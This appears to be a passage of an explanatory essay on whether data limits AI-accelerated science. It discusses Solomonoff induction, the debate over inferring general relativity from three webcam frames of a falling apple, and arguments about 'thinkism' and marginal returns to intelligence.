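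Counting the possible formulas supports their point better than their own bound does. A formula with four levels has up to 15 operators, and six choices for each give about 5 × 10¹¹ arrangements. With five levels there are up to 31 operators and about 10²⁴ arrangements, so an exhaustive search takes almost three trillion times as long. But the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the count, as it did for the chemist's 3.5 billion rules, so it roughly doubles if the numbers in the formula have a fixed number of digits. Faster search can therefore make a law much easier to find, but it doesn't change how many measurements are needed to trust one.

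### Events that nobody can repeat

Researchers who study the past, or whole societies, mostly have to use the records that exist. When explanations predict the same records, more computing cannot tell them apart, but a better choice of records sometimes can. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

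In this field, a good design often relies on finding cases in the record where chance assigned the treatment, much as an experiment would. To learn whether winning office makes politicians rich, one can compare candidates who barely won with candidates who barely lost, because luck largely decides such races. With enough close races, this comparison determines the average effect among them. But if only 2 percent of races are that close, winners in the other 98 percent may differ from losers in ways that nobody recorded. Without further assumptions, Manski's bounds still apply to those races, so the range for the average effect over all races shrinks only from a width of 1 to 0.98. An AI system that finds every close race on record cannot narrow that range further.

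New instruments can add evidence even about the distant past. In 2010, DNA from Neanderthal bones showed that Neanderthals had interbred with modern humans, a question that researchers had been unable to settle from the shapes of the bones. New instruments are unlikely to help with some other questions about single events, such as whether a particular war would have broken out without a particular assassination. That question is counterfactual, and even experiments can leave counterfactual questions unanswered.

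### Whether data will hold automated science back

People who expect data to hold AI back can argue that if experiments take up 60 percent of a project's time, cutting the time for everything else to zero makes the project only 1.7 times as fast. The lower bounds apply to AI systems as well as people, so planning a trial faster doesn't reduce the number of patients needed to establish the same effect with the same design. Zitnik adds that AI scientists themselves have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy results. If so, they will improve most slowly where experiments are hardest.

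The opposing case is that researchers use far more data than the bounds require. Choosing which tests to run reduced the number the chemist needed from 1,500 to nine. Google DeepMind's hurricane model extracted information about wind strength from data that meteorologists had thought too coarse. Each bit of justified prior knowledge reduces the number of examples needed at 1 percent risk by about 69. In the protein and training-run experiments, AI systems already reduce the data they need in similar ways.

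For the early stages of research, the second case looks stronger. The bounds fix how much data it takes to confirm one true finding, but not how much goes into testing ideas that fail, which in many fields is most of the data. If one in ten candidate drugs passes its trials, each success takes ten trials on average. Better prior knowledge that raises the rate to one in two reduces this to two trials. The largest possible gain is a factor of ten, because even a perfect guess needs one trial to confirm it. If the question is whether patients are still well after five years, that trial will take at least five years, whoever designed the drug.

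## How much a superintelligence could infer from little data

A researcher with better prior knowledge needs fewer observations, so a far more capable reasoner might need very few. The best-known guess at how few involves a falling apple and comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI.

In the story, people are much smarter than today, and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes one bit per second. After a month and a half, astronomers have a grid of 4,194,304 bits. Physicists and cryptographers study it for ten years before a second grid arrives, and for another ten before the third. They work out that the grids are pictures of objects moving in five-dimensional space, and find equations for the motion. From the third grid they learn how the objects accelerate, and by the fifth the pictures match their predictions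 almost exactly.

Yudkowsky concludes that scientists, even Einstein, use only a tiny part of the information in their evidence. He writes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as curved space and time, by the third frame of a falling apple. Three frames are the fewest that can show acceleration, since two show only speed. He adds that it might guess the theory from one frame showing a bent blade of grass.

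Yudkowsky claims only that relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration" at that point, perhaps behind Newton's theory, not that it would be confirmed. He accepts that one more bit of data can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, but argues that this limit is far above anything scientists achieve. With a billion equally likely hypotheses, 30 perfectly informative bits are enough to identify the right one, while a reasoner who eliminates only a quarter of the remaining hypotheses with each bit needs about 72.

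### The ideal predictor

Yudkowsky's standard of perfect efficiency is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats everything the reasoner observes as one sequence of bits. Every program that could print such a sequence starts with a weight of 2^(−k), where k is its length in bits, and the weights add up to at most 1. After each bit, the reasoner discards the programs that printed a different bit and predicts the next one by a weighted vote of the rest.

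Suppose the shortest program that prints the true sequence has K bits. Whenever the vote is wrong, the reasoner discards the programs that were wrong, which have at least half of the remaining weight. After K mistakes, at most 2^(−K) of the weight remains. The true program alone has that much, so no other programs are left, and the reasoner makes at most K mistakes however long the sequence is. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise puts the number of errors on the order of K.

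In 1978 Solomonoff proved a version for sources that involve chance. Let μ be the true probability of the next bit, given the earlier ones, and M the predicted probability. As stated in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the squared errors, summed over the whole endless sequence, satisfy

expected total of (M − μ)² ≤ K·ln 2 + a constant,

where K is now the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. For a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most 693 plus the constant. Because the total is finite, the errors have to shrink towards zero. Unlike the bounds for the chemist's rules, this one does not require independent samples, so it applies to successive frames of a film.

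The theorem explains how an ideal reasoner could learn simple laws quickly. Three webcam frames of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, contain about 22 million bits. One participant in the online debate about the apple guessed that general relativity takes less than a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits) to write down. If so, three frames could contain enough information to single out such a law, provided enough of their bits depend on it.

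But the theorem is about predictions, and a reasoner can predict well without finding the true law. If two programs print the same frames, the ratio of their weights never changes. Suppose the program for relativity is 20 bits longer than a rival that predicts the same pixels. Its weight is then about a millionth of the rival's, however many frames the reasoner sees. If it is 100 bits longer, its weight is about 10⁻³⁰ of the rival's. The theorem also doesn't determine when the mistakes occur. A short program can print a billion zeros and then something else, like the emeralds that turn out to be "grue".

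Solomonoff's reasoner starts with every program, so strictly speaking it is considering relativity before it sees any frames. Yudkowsky's claim is interesting only if relativity has a noticeable weight by the third frame, and the theorem does not specify that weight.

Nobody can build this reasoner, because calculating the weights requires knowing which programs will eventually print the observed bits, and no algorithm can always determine this. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), K is *limit computable*, which means that a computer can keep improving its estimate of K by running more programs for longer. The estimate eventually becomes correct, but in general nobody can tell when it has.

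No computable substitute can keep the guarantee for every computable sequence either. For any predictor that runs on a computer, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what it predicts. A program only slightly longer than the predictor can print this sequence, yet the predictor gets every bit wrong. The same limit applies to any superintelligence that runs on a computer.

A predictor can be very close to Solomonoff's on average and still do badly on one particular source. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) measures the average gap between the two over sequences drawn from the mix of all programs. The total squared error on one source can be on the order of this gap times 2^K. With a gap of one millionth and K = 40, that is about a million, compared with about 28 for Solomonoff's predictor. The proof makes the predictions worse only on sequences that are very unlikely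 under the mix but certain under that source, so the average barely changes.

K also depends on the programming language, called the *reference machine*. A program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so changing the language changes K by at most a constant. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls the error bound the key justification for predicting *long* sequences of low complexity, where this constant hardly matters. With only three frames, the constant could decide the outcome. A language with a built-in command for curved spacetime gives relativity an advantage from the start, and the theorem provides no basis for choosing one language over another.

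### What a webcam can see

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, examines this example. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the frames would make Newton's law highly probable and relativity fairly probable. What Yudkowsky wrote is weaker, but most of the objections also apply to it.

titotal grants that the first frames would be very informative. If the apple turns slightly, the patterns near its centre move further across the picture than those near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame suggests acceleration. After that, the gains shrink quickly, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

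The frames don't show that masses attract each other. Two apples that fall side by side accelerate downwards at the same rate and do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against such a force. Two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart in empty space, would each move only about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is a tenth of that because it leaves out the division by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about seven billion times as hard as the other apple pulls on it. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction in the laboratory in 1798 using lead balls of about 160 kg and a sensitive balance, shielded from moving air.

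Many explanations fit the fall itself. The ground might push or pull everything with a constant force, or objects might simply accelerate unless something stops them. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames per second and the apple starts from rest. By the third frame it has fallen 2.2 cm. Some theories differ from a constant downward acceleration by these amounts:

| Explanation | Change in the apple's position by the third frame | What would reveal it |
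|---|---|---|
| The camera is in a steadily accelerating spaceship | None | A view outside |
| Newton's law, with a pull that depends on distance from the Earth's centre | About a quarter of an atom's width | The Moon's orbit |
| General relativity | Roughly a further sixth of an atom's width | Mercury's orbit, or starlight passing the Sun |

Relativity's prediction differs from Newton's by a fraction of about GM/Rc², where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. At the Earth's surface, this is about 7 parts in 10 billion. If each pixel covers a millimetre and the reasoner can locate the apple to within a tenth of a pixel, detecting the difference would take more than 400 trillion falls, by the same calculation as for telling two coins apart. Even that many would be enough only if the reasoner knew the exact strength of gravity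 at that spot, because otherwise Newton's theory with a slightly different strength would fit the same frames.

The spaceship explanation is especially hard to rule out, because relativity itself implies that gravity and steady acceleration are indistinguishable within a small enough region. The evidence that established relativity came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38, an early estimate), and the Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and astronomers needed telescopes, long records and a solar eclipse to measure these effects.

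titotal's conclusion about the frames is a calculation rather than a theorem about learning, but it is very secure. It depends only on well-tested physics and the resolution of the camera, and no amount of intelligence changes either. It shows that the apple's motion cannot favour relativity over simpler rivals. Relativity would therefore have to gain its weight from being simple, or from something else in the picture.

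### Which theory is simpler

titotal argues that simplicity counts against relativity, and even against Newton. For masses to attract each other, there has to be an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times further away than anything visible. Some readers replied that a world larger than the picture is an obvious thing to imagine. They also thought an inverse-square law would be a natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads out evenly from a point weakens with the area of a sphere. titotal agreed that the law would be worth considering, but pointed out that nothing in three frames shows that the force varies with distance at all.

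The main dispute was whether a reasoner should favor Newton's theory of gravity over Einstein's by default. One reader argued that it should not, because the evidence fits both theories once the reasoner suspects that masses attract each other, and Einstein's equations are short for somebody who knows curved geometry as well as people know flat geometry. titotal answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and is easier to compute, and that anyone programming a falling apple would use neither theory, just a constant downward force. The reader objected that this confuses how quick a law is to simulate with how simple it is to state. titotal then conceded that relativity might be simpler for somebody who knows what Einstein knew about light and electricity, but not for somebody with only three pictures.

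In Solomonoff's theory, both are partly right. Running time doesn't affect a program's weight, so relativity isn't penalized for being slow to simulate. But a program has to print the frames, so it must contain a method for solving the equations as well as the equations. Another reader pointed out that it must also connect the laws to the pixels, by specifying that there is a camera, a planet and an apple. This probably takes far more bits than the laws, so a program with stranger laws and a simpler connection could have more weight than the program with the true laws.

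Another reply is that the shortest program might include relativity even though the apple's fall does not require it. Real apples and grass depend on chemistry, light and a star, so the program might generate a whole universe from a few laws and then locate the camera in it. Nobody can calculate whether such a program would be shorter than a direct description of the picture. titotal also revealed that the post's apple and grass pictures were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity. One reader answered that the pictures were still evidence about the universe of whoever made them.

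Which theory is simpler depends on the language used to describe them, so no theorem settles it. Yudkowsky's modest claim is therefore neither proved nor refuted. If it is true, the reasoner gets relativity mainly from its prior assumptions and hardly at all from the apple. Einstein needed few observations, but they were relevant ones: all bodies fall at the same rate, light behaves as the equations of electromagnetism predict, and Mercury's orbit departs slightly from Newtonian predictions. This supports Yudkowsky's point that a discovery can take little data, and titotal's point that the data must bear on the question.

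### Finding the hypothesis takes work

Even if three frames did contain the answer, a reasoner would still have to find it. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a pseudonymous computer scientist, makes this argument and distinguishes the "maximum inference" that data allow from what anyone can compute. If somebody has three siblings, and the first is male and the second female, no intelligence can deduce the sex of the third, because the data don't determine it. In the travelling salesman problem, by contrast, a list of cities and distances determines the shortest tour, but for a couple of hundred cities there are far too many tours to try.

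There are about 10³⁷² tours of 200 cities, too many to try one by one. In 2006, researchers still found the shortest tour of 85,900 points, and proved it was the shortest, using a program that exploited the structure of the problem to rule out vast numbers of tours at once. Scientific laws also can't be found by trying every possibility. A computer that tests a billion billion programs per second for a billion years would get through all the programs of up to about 113 bits, far short of a law of several thousand bits. Einstein found general relativity in about eight years because he did not try every possible law.

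He could avoid it because he started with physics and geometry that others had developed. The essay mainly argues that every reasoner depends on such stored abstractions, just as a child has to learn to multiply before learning to raise numbers to a power. A reasoner can skip a step only if it already has the knowledge that step would provide, either from training or from its design. The essay concludes that a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is mathematically impossible, and that training any AI system must be slow.

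The essay offers no proof of this. Its author concedes that "slow" has no exact definition, and that discovering gravity might take an amount of computation merely proportional to the data. Readers raised AlphaZero, which overtook centuries of human chess theory in hours. It played tens of millions of games to do so, which the author would count as a lot of processing. Another reader noted that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, so the knowledge that people are born with may be quite small. The author replied that turning DNA into a person also uses information in living cells. Another reply was that limits on learning speed surely exist but may be far above human performance. Multiplication speed also has a limit, yet a cheap home computer from 1981 would multiply faster than all of humanity.

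### Thought or experiment

Real AI systems have far more to work with than three pictures, so the practical question is whether science is held back mainly by a lack of thinking or a lack of data. Kevin Kelly, the technology writer (not the philosopher who criticised Occam's razor), coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he argues that no intelligence could work out how the body ages just by reading everything already published. It would need many experiments, and cells take days or years to show results. He also writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

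Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, which is how much one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and lists other factors that can limit research: the speed of the physical world, missing data, complexity (including chaos), laws and customs, and the laws of physics. Like Kelly, he cites particle physics as a field limited more by data than by ideas. But he expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by designing better instruments or replacing slow animal experiments with tests on cells.

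Both sides restated their case in 2026. Teslo (2026) argues in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* that regulation and clinical trials will hold medicine back more than ever, and that faster laboratory research will not solve this. In *A golden age of science is coming*, Smith (2026) points to research suggesting that discoveries require more and more researchers, but expects AI to reverse this trend because it can do things human researchers cannot do even in groups. Mukunda (2026) is more sceptical and argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that learning gets harder the more one already knows.

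They disagree partly about how much information existing data contain. Kelly is provably right about any question that is non-identifiable from existing data, but nobody has shown that ageing is such a question. Kelly also mocked the idea that an AI could quickly solve protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold later learned to predict most protein shapes well from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured. Those measurements took decades, but like the weather data for hurricanes, they contained more information than people had managed to extract.

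The strength of a learned prior is just as uncertain. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a prior that works in every possible world, but it doesn't limit how well a prior can fit ours. Amodei estimates that more and better researchers could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as often. He argues that a few people make many of these discoveries and that some could have been made much earlier. For example, biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. This delay gives his estimate some support, but some of those years went into experiments on what CRISPR does, including one in 2007 that showed how it protects bacteria from viruses. Amodei's tenfold figure is an informed guess, as is any claim that the true figure is close to one.

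The speed of experiments depends partly on nature, as in a trial with a five-year follow-up, and partly on human choices. How long it takes to recruit patients and get approval depends on laws and budgets, and Teslo's argument is mostly about these delays. Kelly treats the pace of living cells as fixed, whereas Amodei hopes to find quicker measurements that can replace slow ones. Both can be right, since a quicker test may answer the same question without speeding up the cell. Only slower experiments can confirm the first time that it does answer the same question.

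*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included 637 researchers in the US and UK. They reported that AI saves them about seven hours a week, but nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Peter Hall's article on the same study, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI is helping less in the laboratory. The backlog suggests that experiments are now scarcer than ideas, as Kelly would expect. But many of those ideas may not be worth testing, and an AI system that could identify them would shorten the backlog without faster experiments.
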